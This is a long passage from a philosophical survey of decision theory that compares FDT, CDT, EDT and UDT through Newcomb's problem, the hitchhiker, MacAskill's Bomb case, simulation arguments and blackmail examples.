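DiGiovanni also considers the objection that every rational decision involves following through on an intention, since there is always a gap between deciding and acting. He replies that in most cases the agent learns nothing relevant during the gap, or the decision already determines what she will do. And when people do get their later selves to follow through, the later selves usually have their own reasons to do so. Someone who has dragged herself to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone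 who has promised to keep a secret will feel guilty if she tells it. But he struggles to imagine feeling worse about taking both boxes when the money is in plain view.

He accepts that it might be useful to convince oneself in advance that updateless choice is rational. But he worries that people who do so will also choose updatelessly where there is no benefit. They may act on behalf of an earlier self who never existed, or forgo money to honour a "commitment" that never bound them and so never influenced a predictor.

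Time-slice rationality is most convincing when the agent's evidence has changed, as it has for someone who can now see what is in the boxes. It is less convincing in the seller's case, where the agent knows the same things about the boxes and wants the same outcome on both Monday and Tuesday. It is difficult to see why the agent should pay on Monday to be protected from its own choice on Tuesday.

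EDT is inconsistent too, for example about the clear boxes, and Conitzer constructed a sure loss for EDT agents who are repeatedly woken without remembering previous wakings. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a problem with several choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is inconsistent under the assumptions about belief that these charges rely on. Anyone who insists on consistency therefore has to reject one of the postulates or assumptions, but someone who finds all of them more obvious than the consistency requirement can reasonably give up the requirement instead.

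### Different ways to be consistent

If an agent does want her plans and acts to agree, though, she can change her plans to fit her later acts or change her acts to fit her plans.

The first option is sophisticated choice, in which the agent considers only plans she will want to carry out, so she never abandons one. This falls short of Schwarz's principle, because a sophisticated hitchhiker would still choose the plan to pay if she could be sure of following it. If she has no way to bind herself to that plan, she dies in the desert. But sophisticated choice achieves what many people want from consistency, since the agent is never surprised by her own behaviour.

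Resolute choice is the second, and economists have worked out what it involves in problems without predictors. Wakker starts from a result that Peter Hammond published in 1988. An agent who keeps to her plans and ignores branches that can no longer occur is more or less committed to maximising expected utility. Theorists who want to allow other preferences have to give up one of those two conditions. Some give up consistency and recommend sophisticated choice. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen keep consistency and let branches that didn't occur affect the agent's choice.

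Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but thinks a coin toss is fairest. Abigail wins. If the mother ignored the branch in which Benjamin would have won, she would face her original choice and want to toss again. Most people think she should give Abigail the treat, because Benjamin has already had his chance.

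Here it seems natural to care about what might have happened, because fairness depends on it. Paying the predictor after tails requires the agent to care about a lost branch when only money is at stake. Wakker shows that the resolute agent has to consider what she would have *decided* in the other branches, as well as what she would have received. He admits that this makes the method hard to apply, since a decision now may depend on everything that could have happened earlier and didn't. Machina suggests ignoring events from long ago if their influence has faded.

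UDT secures agreement in a third way. The agent always judges policies by her prior beliefs, so nothing she learns later can make her plan look worse to her.

An agent who keeps to her plan in this way may still have a bad plan. Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, consider an agent who evaluates each act while holding fixed what her plan specifies for other observations. They prove that all her consistent plans are the best available in advance if and only if her preferences are *decomposable*. Her preferences are decomposable if, whenever she would want to switch from plan a to plan b neither on one observation alone nor on the others alone, she wouldn't want to switch on all of them. The agent who could take $10 or $20 after a coin toss violates this condition, so she can stick to a plan of taking $10 even though a plan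 of taking $20 is better.

An agent can also accept what FDT's defenders say about prediction without accepting dynamic consistency. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay describes a time-slice version of FDT, whose followers consider the effects of their algorithm's output but also take their present evidence at face value. Such an agent would take one box in the original Newcomb problem, but both if she could see what was in them. She would also refuse to pay the predictor after the coin lands tails.

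Finally, an agent who wants to act on her earlier plan has to know which earlier time to plan from. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this difficulty with policy-CDT. Suppose the predictor scans the agent on Friday and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If that is her only decision, policy-CDT agrees with CDT and she takes both boxes. Now suppose that on Thursday she also had to decide whether to eat a peppermint. If she counts this as the first decision in the sequence, she should follow the plan she would have committed to before making it. That plan is to take one box, because the scan had not yet taken place. Whether she gives up $1,000 on Saturday therefore depends on whether she had an unrelated decision to make on Thursday.

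## Does ending up richer show that a choice was rational?

The hitchhiker who pays gets home alive, and the Newcomb agent who takes one box usually gets a million dollars. Someone who sees no need for dynamic consistency may still find this a good reason to prefer a policy-level theory, since its followers end up better off. The argument is named after David Lewis's 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?", which is the question one-boxers ask two-boxers.

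### The taunt and the reply

Schwarz reads the FDT paper as arguing that we should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. One-boxers do better than two-boxers even when the boxes are clear, so on this argument one-boxing is rational and a theory that forbids it is mistaken.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered that a predictor can reward irrationality. If a billionaire paid people to believe that the earth is flat, flat-earthers would be rich, but their wealth wouldn't show that they reason well. Similarly, one-boxers are rich because the predictor pays people it expects to leave the $1,000 behind.

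Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks people often misstate this reply by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. The predictor rewards people he expects to take one box, and he would do so whether or not one-boxing was rational. On Greene's reading, Gibbard, Harper and Lewis claimed only that the act the predictor rewards happens to be irrational. Two-boxers should then accept that rational people sometimes end up worse off.

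Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the reply works only against a theory we already know to be bad, such as "alphabetical decision theory", on which the agent picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make followers of that theory rich, but they would choose badly almost everywhere else. With FDT, the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational, so a critic can't assume that it isn't. This is fair, but a two-boxer can make the same complaint about the argument from utility, which assumes that rational people are the ones who prosper.

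The argument doesn't favour EDT for long, since, as Greene points out, its success doesn't extend to the clear boxes.

### Acts or theories

Greene suggests treating each decision problem as an imaginary experiment, like a drug trial. The experimenter describes the agent's beliefs, imagines a situation in which those beliefs match the real chances, and works out how well people do on average. For the last step, the experimenter must choose what to vary.

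In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter could vary the act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the forecast. Taking both boxes then brings $1,000 more than taking one. Or she could vary the theory people follow, starting before the forecast and letting the forecast change with it. People whose theory recommends one-boxing then end up far richer on average. Both results are correct, so we can't use the money to judge which choice is rational until we know which experiment measures rationality.

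Greene favours varying the decision theory. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep someone from her goals, but it would be odd if her rationality did so too. Once we remove the other differences between people, those who do best should therefore be the most rational. A two-boxer can agree that it is odd for rationality to keep someone from her goals, and explain this by how unusual the predictor is.

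Even on Greene's approach, one-boxing doesn't always win. If the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, her decision theory can't have influenced it. An experiment that let the forecast vary would test whatever produces agents of her kind, which Greene considers a separate subject from the agent's rationality. FDT still recommends one-boxing when the forecast predates her birth, if the forecast depends on the output of her algorithm.

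Meacham's cohesive theory has a related problem. On its causal version, one-boxing is the best strategy only if the predictor has not yet made its forecast, and the agent must judge whether that is so from beliefs that include no evidence about the date. Greene calculates that with the usual prizes and a nearly perfect predictor, she should take both boxes if her initial probability of being located before the forecast is less than about 0.001. It is hard to see how anyone could assign that initial probability without evidence about the date.

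### Fair problems

Since any decision theory does badly against someone who punishes its followers, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. A predictor may pay people for being likely to take one box, however they reach that decision, but may not pay them for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that agents can control what they do but may not control which decision procedure they run. When they wrote, they had found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

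Greene similarly requires that the rule for rewarding people make no essential reference to their decision theory. If someone poisoned every patient who took a flu drug, a placebo would do better in the trial, but we would learn nothing about how well the drug treats flu.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog offers several counterexamples in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). In one, a government tortures everyone who believes FDT. In another, a predictor gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The fairness condition excludes both cases, because the government punishes a belief and the predictor pays for behaviour in a different problem. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this restriction begs the question. If FDT's defenders may ignore benefits that don't come from the agent's algorithm, causal decision theorists may ignore benefits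 that her act doesn't cause, and each theory then wins by its own standard.

The objection is partly right. The condition doesn't refer to algorithms, and a two-boxer could accept it. But it treats a payment based on a *forecast* of the agent's act as a payment for her behaviour. A two-boxer will say that the forecast was settled before she acted, so calling the problem fair doesn't show that her present choice is responsible for what is in the box.

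Bentham's Bulldog also claims that EDT agents do best in the smoking lesion problem, since people who don't smoke are healthier on average. This doesn't follow, because EDT agents refrain from smoking whether or not they have the lesion. As a group, they are healthier only if people with the lesion are less likely to follow EDT.

It can be hard to tell whether a predictor meets the condition. Suppose he asks everyone which theory they accept, expects FDT's followers to take one box, and so fills that box for them. His rule is based only on predicted acts, but a follower of CDT who takes one box on a whim will find it empty, so in practice the predictor is paying people for their theory.

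Fairness is harder to judge in problems that contain a copy of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts in the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The rule mentions only acts, yet that agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. They regard this as unfair to the FDT agent and would compare her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

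Schwarz's Procreation case has the same structure, because the father follows FDT. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* argues that a fair comparison must offer the followers of each theory the same payoffs and probabilities. It describes a reversed version in which the father follows CDT, and claims that FDT agents would then live happily without children. The reversal fails because a CDT father facing the same choice would have declined to have children, so he would probably have no son, whether a follower of FDT or of CDT.

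A better fix is to have the father follow whichever theory his son follows. An FDT agent then has a miserable life, and a CDT agent probably never exists. Among people who are alive to make the choice, followers of CDT are happier. FDT does better only if we also count the CDT agents who were never born.

The same question arises for the clear boxes. One-boxers do much better on average across everyone the predictor assesses. But among people who see a full box, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. A policy-level theorist can justify counting everyone on the grounds that the agent is choosing for every situation she might have been in. An act-level theorist rejects that reason, and we can't tell from the figures which theorist is right.

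### Contests between theories

Several authors have tried to make the comparison more precise with simulations and formal models. Their results depend heavily on how they assume the forecast, or another player's behaviour, is connected to the agent.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) was an early attempt to have FDT compete directly with other theories. Topper wanted to avoid arguments about metaphysics and adopt whichever theory best maximised utility. Topper reports that FDT does well in standard game theory problems as well as in those its defenders had already discussed.

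An evolutionary contest tests theories rather than acts, but it doesn't always favour FDT. Suppose some members of a population follow FDT and the rest follow CDT. They meet in random pairs and play the twin dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and defecting always pays $1,000 more than cooperating. If players can recognise each other's theory, FDT agents cooperate among themselves and defect against CDT agents, so they earn far more than CDT agents.

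If agents can't recognise one another, an FDT agent reasons that a fraction f of her possible opponents will decide as she does. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000f dollars to her and defecting is worth $1,000, so she cooperates if f is above 0.001. A CDT agent in the same population defects and averages 1,000,000f + 1,000 dollars. This is always $1,000 more than the FDT agent earns, so CDT would spread at FDT's expense. Yudkowsky and Soares could call this contest unfair because only the FDT agent has to play against copies of herself, but real populations may well be like this.

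### A predictor who reads the policy

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a program that selects policies. When it can't assign probabilities to its hypotheses, it scores each policy by the worst result that any hypothesis allows. When an observation rules out a branch, the program carries forward that branch's value so that its later evaluations agree with its earlier ones.

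In their Newcomb problem, the clear box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The program chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor of accuracy α, which ranges from 0.5 to 1, reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average payoff is therefore

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

This rises with p if 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, which means that α is above 0.55. The two simple policies give these averages:

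| Accuracy | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 55% | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 75% | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $1.00 |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 55% and one box when it was above, as it should. But the program had little to learn, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and its model of the world already made the prediction depend on its policy. A two-boxer can accept the result, since she also thinks it is best to have a one-boxing policy when a predictor is about to read it. She denies that someone already standing in front of the boxes is still choosing the policy that the predictor read.

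The experiment does show why it matters that the program evaluates whole policies. Aryal and colleagues cite James Bell and others, who showed in 2021 that programs that learn the value of each action separately can settle only on ratifiable policies in problems like Newcomb's. One-boxing isn't ratifiable, so these programs can't settle on it even when it pays best.

### Teaching everyone a theory

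Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often call one theory better than another without saying what they are measuring. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow a given theory, for example through education. By this measure, the best theory is the one that would give people the highest average utility.

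Let x be the small prize and z the large one. If everyone followed d, the average in Newcomb's problem would be

E[U(d)] = x × P(an agent takes both) + z × [1 − P(the predictor expects both)]

Sjölander assumes that CDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents take one. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Each person gains x from the switch and loses zΔ on average, so CDT does better if Δ is less than x/z. With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. For the predictor that Aryal and colleagues used, Δ is 2α − 1 and x/z is 0.1, which again gives their threshold of 55%.

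But a predictor can be accurate even when Δ is zero. Suppose he relies on age, sex and education, and these strongly influence which theory people accept. He could be right 99% of the time. If the policy-maker then taught everyone CDT without altering these traits, the predictor's forecasts would stay the same, Δ would be zero, and everyone would be $1,000 better off than if they had all learned EDT. The forecasts would change if he instead studied people's eye movements or brain activity and their theory affected those. So the observation that one-boxers are rich isn't enough for the argument from utility, which also requires that people would become rich by changing their theory.

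### When it pays to randomise

Sjölander also considers agents who take both boxes with some probability r. Let q(r) be the probability that the predictor expects such an agent to take both. The average payoff is xr + z[1 − q(r)]. If the slope of q is always less than x/z, always taking both is best, and if it is always greater, always taking one is best. Otherwise, according to Sjölander, the best agent randomises, with r at the point where the slope of q equals x/z.

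This also requires q to get steeper as r increases. Suppose the predictor runs two simulations, each of which randomises independently, and he leaves the box empty only if both take two boxes. Then q(r) = r², and with the usual prizes the best value of r is 0.0005. The agent gains an average of 25 cents by randomising. Now suppose he leaves the box empty if *either* simulation takes two boxes. The slope of q equals x/z at r = 0.9995, but that is the worst possible policy, with an average payoff of about $999.75.

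Randomising can earn more than always taking one box if the predictor bets on the likelier act. An agent who takes both boxes 49% of the time would always find the opaque box full and would average $1,000,490. Randomising never beats the better of the two fixed policies, always taking one box or always taking both, if the chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing changes linearly with the agent's chance of doing it, as in the experiment by Aryal and colleagues.

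### A Newcomb problem that could really happen

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, tries to settle the matter by describing versions of the problem that someone could set up. A participant spends a short time in an examination room. The predictor bases his forecast on what he observes there and perhaps on facts such as her age, grades and birthplace. After he has filled the boxes, she has plenty of time to think and may change her mind.

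The predictor only needs to be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, which with the usual prizes means slightly better than a coin toss. Neal argues that he could do this with present-day technology, using ordinary statistical patterns. The participant knows how accurate he is, and nothing else she knows about herself should change her estimate of how likely he is to have foreseen her choice. That last condition is hard to meet, because people usually know more about their own reasoning than their age and grades reveal.

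Neal concludes that she should take both boxes, as CDT recommends. FDT recommends the same if the forecast depends only on traits that correlate with her choice, such as where she was born, because her algorithm's output doesn't affect those traits. But one-boxers would still leave richer on average, so an evidential decision theorist could ask followers of FDT why they aren't rich. In these scenarios, the argument from utility counts against FDT as much as against CDT.

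FDT's defenders can answer that one-boxers are richer because of their traits, and that a participant wouldn't acquire those traits by taking one box. This is a good answer, but defenders who give it can no longer use average winnings as a neutral test, because the answer relies on a view about what depends on the agent's choice. A causal decision theorist makes a very similar argument about the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has modelled the agent's reasoning.

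Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the right processing is enough for consciousness, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious. As in the counterfactual mugging, the participant might then be the simulation, and her choice might cause the payment. Neal concludes that CDT recommends one-boxing in this case. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, she may do best to choose at random.

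Bentham's Bulldog rejects a similar argument that some defenders of FDT make. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case a conscious participant knows she is real. And a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care how much money the real participant gets. Neal's conclusion about CDT therefore depends on whether the simulation is conscious and what it wants, as well as how accurate it is.

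### Good policies and irrational acts

If acts and theories do well in different experiments, each side may be right about the one it evaluates. Parfit describes a case like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational even though what he does under its influence is irrational, a combination Parfit called "rational irrationality".

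In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) builds on this idea with a general view he calls "global CDT", which applies CDT's standard to rules, dispositions and characters as well as to acts. A causal decision theorist can therefore consistently praise a disposition to take one box and condemn the act of doing so.

The same distinction applies to blackmail. Suppose a predictor blackmails people for $100 only if he expects them to pay. Everyone agrees that it is better to be someone who would refuse. On the separate view, an agent who is blackmailed anyway and faces ruin should pay the $100 and wish she had been someone who would refuse.

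In a comment on an essay by Elias Schmied, Kenny Easwaran similarly suggests that CDT is correct about which act is rational and FDT is correct about which decision algorithm is rational. On his view, Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm needn't output the rational act, though people assume it must. He compares this to the dispute between act and rule utilitarians, where the best moral rule sometimes requires an act that isn't the best one available.

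Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that this misdescribes FDT. The theory ranks the possible outputs of the algorithm an agent already runs, not the different algorithms she might run. FDT's defenders are therefore making a claim about the act itself. They think an agent who takes both boxes has acted wrongly, even if nobody asks her to assess her disposition. Assessing acts and dispositions separately keeps much of their advice about what sort of agent to be, but rejects their central claim about the act.

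### FDT as a theory of commitment

Schmied's essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, turns the idea of cooperating with one's past self into a general proposal. Everyone would sometimes like to bind herself in advance, so an agent could make one "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. She can do this without knowing exactly what the commitment covers, which Schmied's "commitment theory" is meant to work out.

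Such an agent pays at the cash machine even if she thinks paying is irrational. Schmied intends the commitment to give the same practical advice as FDT and to cover more cases than global CDT. Suppose the mugger's question is about a digit of π that the agent already knows is odd. No disposition she could adopt now would benefit her, but she might still ask what she would have committed to before she knew.

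Whether the advice is the same depends on when she makes the commitment. Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent who commits today becomes the successor that CDT would choose, which ignores forecasts made before today. Schmied answered that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell whether they would make the great commitment or adopt FDT. That is reasonable as practical advice, but the two theories aren't equivalent, since they still disagree about cases where a predictor has already made a detailed forecast. Another commenter on Schmied's essay noted that the commitment would lead the agent to disregard only what she learned after making it, since she would have no reason to commit to ignoring what she already knew.

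Wei Dai raised a different objection in the discussion of the essay on LessWrong. A main aim of theories such as UDT was to find an account of rationality under which an agent should do what is rational at all times. Until someone has ruled out such an account, Dai doesn't want to concede that people should make their future selves irrational. Schmied suggested saying instead that rationality has two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that this would win over more people but make the concept of rationality less clear.

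Treating policies and acts separately settles part of the dispute. Both sides can give much the same advice about what to teach people, how to design an agent or which habits to acquire before anyone makes a forecast. But the hitchhiker at the cash machine still has to decide whether to pay. Her policy was a good one, yet keeping the money would now leave her $1,000 better off.

As with resolute choice, this question is hard only if her commitment has neither changed what she wants nor removed her alternatives. In that case, she needs to know which of the two assessments to act on. Anyone who advises her has sided with the act-level theories if they tell her to keep the money because that is the rational act, or with the policy-level ones if they tell her to pay. Schmied, who is sympathetic to FDT, accepts that its supporters must explain to someone already in the situation what to do and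 why.

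## The cost of not revising when the prediction is seen to be wrong

When the hitchhiker pays at the cash machine, she does what the driver expected, and she is alive because the driver expected it. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a harder case, in which the agent can see that the predictor expected her to depart from her policy, and following it anyway will kill her.

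### Bomb

The agent must take one of two open boxes. The Left box holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her to predict her choice. If he expected her to take Right, he put a bomb in Left, and if he expected her to take Left, he put nothing there. His error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). He left a note saying that he expected her to take Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and she knows that nobody will predict her actions again.

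CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left, because if her function's output were "Left", the simulation would have had the same output, that box would be empty, and she would save $100.

MacAskill objects that this breaks a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If an agent is certain which state of the world she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. In Bomb, one act brings death and the other a loss of $100. MacAskill argues that a similar principle would cover near-certainty, in reply to defenders who might say that nobody should be completely certain that a bomb is there. If death is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000, as it was for the hitchhiker, taking Left makes sense on her present evidence only if she is more than 99.99% sure that the bomb is a dud or an illusion.

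Let D be her loss, in dollars, from burning to death. If her policy is to take Left, she dies only when the predictor errs, so her average loss is D/10²⁴. If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, she loses $100 almost every time. Judged in advance, taking Left is the better policy if D is less than $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year.

Most people accept small risks of death for small gains, even though some would say that no sum of money could make up for burning to death. Someone who accepts a one-in-ten-million risk of dying to drive across town and save $100 is treating death as a loss of at most $1 billion. By that standard, taking Left is easily the better policy.

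But an agent who follows the policy with the bomb in front of her gives up her life to save $100. She loses D − $100 in one case out of 10²⁴ by refusing to revise, whereas she would lose $100 in nearly all the others if she were predictably willing to revise.

Guaranteed Payoffs would also forbid the hitchhiker to pay, as several people pointed out in the comments on MacAskill's critique, because she is certain that she is in the city and that paying will cost her $1,000. So nobody who thinks she should pay can use the principle against FDT. They can still distinguish the two cases with Gauthier's test, which compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. The hitchhiker's commitment passes. A commitment to taking Left fails once the agent sees the bomb, since without the commitment she would have lost only $100. Gauthier would tell her to abandon it. A good predictor will foresee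 this, so she will nearly always find a bomb and pay $100 to avoid burning.

### What the simulated agent saw

Some defenders reply that MacAskill has left out an essential detail, which is what the simulated agent saw when she chose. If she read the note too, the predictor must have written it before he knew what she would do, so it carries no information about the bomb. The real agent can see the bomb without the note, but defenders can still ask what the simulated agent saw in the Left box.

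The answer decides which policy is best. The agent might see a bomb or an empty box, so she has four policies, with these average losses:

| On seeing a bomb | On seeing Left empty | Predictor simulates her seeing a bomb | Predictor simulates her seeing Left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | D/10²⁴ | D/10²⁴ |
| Right | Left | about $100 | $100/10²⁴ |
| Right | Right | $100 | $100 |
| Left | Right | about $100 + D/10²⁴ | about D |

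If the predictor simulated her looking at an empty box, the second policy, taking Left when it is safe and paying when it isn't, is best for any D above $100. A policy-level theory then recommends the same choice as CDT when she sees the bomb, so the case is not a counterexample. MacAskill needs the version in which the simulated agent saw a bomb.

A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) considers a predictor who sometimes leaves a note, whichever box he expects the agent to take. She might then see no note, a note forecasting Left or a note forecasting Right. With two choices in each case, she has 2³ = 8 possible policies. One is to do the opposite of whatever the note forecasts. If she has that policy, any note that truthfully reports his prediction makes the prediction wrong, so a predictor who errs only once in 10²⁴ cases can almost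 never leave her one. The commenter concludes that on nearly any assumptions about when notes appear, an FDT agent who reads that the bomb is in Left should take Right.

This criticism of the original wording is fair, but the case is easy to repair. In the repaired version, the predictor works out only what the agent would do if she saw both the bomb and the note. If she would take Right, he leaves both, and otherwise he leaves neither. An agent who would take Left on seeing them therefore sees them only if the predictor has made a mistake. This is the rule from the version of Newcomb's problem with clear boxes, with a bomb in place of the money, and the best policy under it is to take Left.

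### A branch that almost nobody reaches

The most direct defence accepts that the agent should take Left. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) stresses that someone with this policy "virtually never" finds a bomb. If she had faced the problem once a second since the Big Bang, her chance of having seen even one bomb would be about one in two million. The essay quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's objection to calling the victims of a plane crash morons for boarding. We should judge their decision by what they knew when they made it.

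Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, similarly compares the agent in front of the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. He thinks the agent has no better grounds for complaint.

The agent in Bomb learns of the danger while she can still avoid it for $100, so neither comparison quite fits her. The passengers boarded before they could know about the crash, and any of them would have got off if they had found out in time. The gambler's money is already gone. The agent is more like a passenger who hears at the gate that her plane will certainly crash.

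Vaniver has a better example, in which the loser of a bet still has a choice. A predictor bets $2 against an agent's $1 on the toss of a fair coin. Either of them can back out after losing, and he will pay her only if he expects that she would have paid him. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 to her. If she follows Guaranteed Payoffs, she backs out whenever she loses, so he never pays her when she wins. Following the principle can therefore cost an agent money. But the bet is a small version of the counterfactual mugging, and someone who would refuse to pay $100 in that case can also refuse to pay $1 in this one.

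MacAskill also questions the standard behind Demski's defence, which is that an FDT agent does best as judged by her prior. He imagines someone who used to expect that she would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Judged by her prior, he says, she should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers that the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer. Demski is right about this case, because no one is predicting which sandwich she will choose.

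Demski adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers do across that whole process. In Bomb, the process includes all the agents who found an empty box. If MacAskill had said only that one box means death and the other costs $100, CDT and EDT agents would see the same problem, but an FDT agent would see a completely different one with an obvious answer.

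The two sides disagree mainly about how much it matters how the agent came to face the bomb. An act-level theorist thinks this history matters only as evidence about what is in the boxes, and the agent can already see what is in them.

One commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* argues that the bomb case doesn't stipulate that the situation is real. The predictor has to consider what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, whether or not she ever sees one, so the scene may exist only in his imagination. Another commenter finds this incoherent, because anything happening to an agent is real. The first commenter would have a point if the predictor were infallible, since someone who takes Left would never face a bomb. But MacAskill's predictor makes mistakes, so the situation is possible, and it is fair to ask what the agent should do in it.

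### The agent who might be the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* offers a defence that doesn't require the agent to accept a certain death. It begins with Identical Rooms, a case in which a fair coin toss determines which of two identical rooms an agent wakes in. She can't tell which room she is in. She may take a box that holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. She should take it, since it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what she should do if the coin landed tails would be pointless, because she can't tell whether it did.

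The essay argues that MacAskill asks a pointless question of this kind. The simulated agent and the real agent see the same bomb, so an agent who sees it can't know which she is. If she is the simulation and takes Left, nobody burns, and the real agent finds an empty box.

Uncertainty about whether she is the simulation doesn't by itself make Left the better choice for the agent in Bomb. Taking Left saves her $100 if she is the simulation and kills her if she is not. In Identical Rooms, by contrast, the possible gain is a hundred times the possible loss.

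Suppose she cares about the real agent as much as about herself, and considers herself equally likely to be anyone who sees the bomb. Her answer then depends on what she already expects to do:

- If she expects to take Right, the simulated agent and the real one will both see a bomb, so she has a 50% chance of being either. Taking Left would save $100 if she is the simulation and cost D − $100 if she is real. Right is better whenever D is above $200.
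- If she expects to take Left, the simulated agent always sees a bomb, but the real one sees it only once in 10²⁴ cases. She is therefore almost certain that she is the simulation. If she took Right, she would cause the predictor to put a bomb in front of a real agent who would probably take it. Left is better.

Either expectation supports itself, so an agent who reasons causally in this way may act on either. This fits a more general result from Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024). In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, they look for reasonable beliefs about being simulated that would make CDT agree with the policy that is best in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, that policy is among those a CDT agent may follow. In Bomb, she may also follow the other policy, so the possibility of being simulated doesn't show that she must take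 Left.

The argument also requires her to care about the real agent. A commenter on MacAskill's critique describes someone who cares only about what happens to herself. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. The commenter notes that UDT can't represent this preference, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent. Someone replied that even a selfish person would have committed to taking Left before she opened her eyes, but she can answer that she made no such commitment.

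Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent knows she is real. This would block the argument altogether. A defender can reply that an accurate simulation would have to include every premise that affects her choice. If "I am conscious" is one of them, the simulated reasoning will include it too, although it will be false there. That is a good reason to think the forecast still depends on her output, but it doesn't make her unsure who she is, because an unconscious process isn't anyone she could be.

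FDT's recommendation never depended on the possibility that the agent is a simulation. Another commenter on the 2025 essay changes the story so that the predictor analyses the agent's brain without simulating her. She then has no particular reason to think she might be a simulation, but FDT still appears to recommend Left, because the prediction still depends on her output. She really would be choosing to burn, and a defender of FDT would have to rely on how rarely this happens.

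### Bomb as extortion

A commenter on the same essay suggests that Bomb is a blackmail problem if the predictor considers how the agent would respond to the note. On this reading, the agent should be someone who never pays blackmail, which means refusing to pay when a threat arrives.

The proponent of pragmatic FDT developed this argument in mid-2026 with a ransomware example. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. The company can pay (taking Right) or refuse and suffer a large loss (taking Left). Failed attacks are costly for the extortionist, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company that would refuse is almost never attacked, but once in a trillion trillion cases he misjudges one and it loses its data. On this reading, the company accepts that loss in exchange for being known to refuse, just as players in ordinary games often accept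 a loss in one branch to gain in others.

The story differs from Bomb only in giving the predictor a motive. This makes refusing seem more sensible, but partly for reasons MacAskill excluded. A real company that refuses to pay discourages the next extortionist, whereas the agent in Bomb has no one to discourage, because her predictor is dead and she will never meet anyone again.

Schwarz's blackmail case leaves those reasons out. The victim has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and the blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that he will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

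Schwarz agrees that it helps to be someone blackmailers avoid, and suggests another way to become one. If the victim is so proud that he would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit, CDT recommends refusing. Such pride wouldn't help in Bomb, because there is nobody left to defy.

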